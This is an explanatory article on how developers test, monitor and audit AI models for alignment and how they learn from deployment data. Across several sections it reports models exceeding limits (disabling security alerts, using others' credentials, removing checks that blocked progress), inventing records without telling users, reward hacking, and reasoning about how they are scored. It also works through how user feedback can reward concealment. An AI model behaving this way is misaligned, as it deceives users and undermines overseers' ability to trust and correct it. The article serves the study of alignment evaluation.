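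By November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment at scale after public release.

### Testing, watching and provoking

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI published a post on how it measures alignment, meaning how far it can trust a model to behave as intended. OpenAI uses three methods because nobody can test a model in every situation it might face.

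A fixed test gives every model the same tasks, such as one in which an agent has an incentive to hide an obstacle from the user. Developers can then see whether a failure has become more or less common, but they have to know about it before they can write the test.

Monitoring models during training and use can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehavior and can change or pause a run. It also monitors real work inside the company. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent treated the instruction as covering security alerts too and disabled them. A test writer would probably not have thought of that case. But monitors miss some failures, rare ones may take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, developers learn less about what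 the model would have done without it. Monitoring internal work is also limited because researchers at OpenAI use agents differently from most other people.

The third method uses auditor agents, which spend a lot of computing power searching for failures. An auditor changes the task or the environment, watches how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. OpenAI's auditor agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the auditor chose conditions to provoke it.

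### Worse behavior in tests than in use

A model that recognizes a test may change its behavior. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, although the usual worry is that they will behave better. The OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respected warnings they came across during a task, then looked at comparable situations in anonymized records of Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. Their written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

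Success seems to depend heavily on how the model interprets the test. A warning in a file may be a genuine restriction, but it could also be a malicious instruction planted to mislead the agent. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it to be about resisting planted instructions.

Those figures are only correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective substantially raised the success rate, and naming the wrong one lowered it. This supports their explanation, although they matched test and production cases only approximately. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The test could therefore help rank models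 even though it underestimated how well they would behave.

Training may make such guessing more common. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning that goes outside a task's scenario to consider how the task is scored or supervised. Its researchers found that metagaming increased during some of the reinforcement learning meant to improve the capabilities of o3 and newer models. Tracking a model through training gives better evidence of training's effect than comparing finished products, but it does not identify which rewards caused the increase.

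### Replaying real conversations

One way to make tests more realistic is to build them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method that starts with ChatGPT conversations stripped of identifying information. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for misbehavior, and the misbehavior rate serves as a forecast of the rate after release.

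These replays looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. A model asked to tell tests from real use classified 99% to 100% of runs from ordinary test suites as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

The forecasts were better at predicting the direction of a change than its size. Among kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast rates were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the replay environment differed from the real one.

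Agents are harder to replay, because their actions change files and other systems. In one study, a language model simulated the replies from an agent's tools. At first, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original run, a matching copy of the code, past tool replies, and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

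Replays can still miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including a case.

### Training on what happens next

The methods so far use deployment to find faults, while *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) uses it as a source of training data. The paper starts from the observation that every action by an agent has a visible consequence, such as a reply from the user or an error message from a program. A judge model reads the action and its consequence and extracts up to two signals.

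The first signal is a score. The judge gives the action +1 if its consequence suggests success, −1 if it suggests failure, and 0 if the result is unclear. For example, a user who asks the same question again is probably dissatisfied, so the earlier answer gets −1.

The second signal is a correction. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the agent's own model would now be to choose each possible next token. Training then moves the model toward those probabilities without the hint, so that it learns to check the file before anyone complains. For each token $v$, the size of the correction depends on

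$$\Delta_v=\text{clip}\big(\log\pi_T(v\mid s,h)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(v\mid s),\,-C,\,C\big).$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and the reply so far, $h$ is the hint, $\pi_T$ is the model with the hint and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model without it. If the hint raises a token's probability from 10% to 60%, the difference in log probability is $\ln 6\approx1.8$. The clip function limits this to $C$, which was 1 in the main experiment, so that one odd hint can't change the model too much.

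Scores are available more often than corrections, since a reply such as "thanks, looks good" can be scored but contains no correction. Corrections carry more information because they apply to individual tokens. The system adds the two training losses, with equal weight by default.

For the main test, a language model played three users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading and the teacher wanted warm comments. None stated the preference in their first message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to satisfy the user three times in a row. The table gives the averages over five trials.

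| Method | Sessions needed, one shared model | Sessions needed, separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes about the user (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Stored notes about the user (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly worked better than using either alone. But with a separate model for each user, training was no faster than storing notes and leaving the model unchanged. Training was faster only when the three users shared a model, perhaps because their preferences were related.

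The researchers also added step scores to the final result when training agents on other tasks. The agents' score rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool-calling problems and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks that involved operating a computer screen. The second comparison used tasks from the training set.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, reports training a coding agent on feedback from real users' interactions with it. Results improved on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The team considers users the most faithful judges because they know what they wanted, and relatively hard to fool because they care whether the result is useful.

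### What a satisfied user does not notice

That is more convincing for a program someone runs the same afternoon than for advice whose consequences take months to appear. The Qwen Team acknowledges that people often cannot state everything they expect until a failure exposes what they left out, so a user who doesn't mention a missing security check may never have thought of it.

The OpenClaw-RL experiment did not test for hidden errors. The simulated assistant objected to any grading shorter than 100 tokens, and success did not depend on whether the grades were right, so a long, wrong assessment could count as a success. The student's preference is also a problem, because homework that hides its origin satisfies the student but not the teacher who has to grade it.

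In real use, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and classify it as a form of reward hacking. Users who received the right number would have had little reason to complain. The researchers measured the behavior with a grading model that read GPT-5.4's reasoning, which users normally do not see in full, and found it in about one reply in 2,800.

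User feedback can even favor concealment. Suppose an agent has lost some records, as did the models that OpenAI's auditors caught inventing replacements. If it admits the loss, half of users rate it −1 and the rest rate it 0, for an average of −0.5. If it invents the records, users who notice rate it −1 and those who don't rate it +1, so the average is $1-2p$, where $p$ is the probability that a user notices. Inventing the records therefore scores higher on average if users notice less than 75% of the time.

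Some feedback may also be deliberately harmful. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could corrupt a model that learns from them directly, and that a personalized model may absorb private information. They call for stronger filtering of the training data.

### Several changes and no control group

To measure the thumbs signal's effect on GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to train two versions that differed only in that signal and randomly assign users to them. It already runs randomized trials before releases, but its accounts of the GPT-4o update and the long-running model include no such comparison. Before restoring access to the paused long-running model, OpenAI changed the training, added the monitor and gave users more control. Any of these changes could explain why no serious evasion followed.

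Chance could also explain the absence of failures. If $n$ independent sessions pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 300 such sessions, a rate of one in 100 would still be possible. OpenAI does not give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate this upper limit.

Most of this evidence also comes from one company describing its own products. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more failures than one that doesn't, so the number of published incidents is a poor way to compare companies. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery for themselves, but outsiders depend on OpenAI's disclosures to learn about failures in internal use.

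Outsiders can run a weaker version of the replay test. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat contains chatbot conversations, so the researchers caution that public data would need separate validation before anyone used it to forecast how agents behave.
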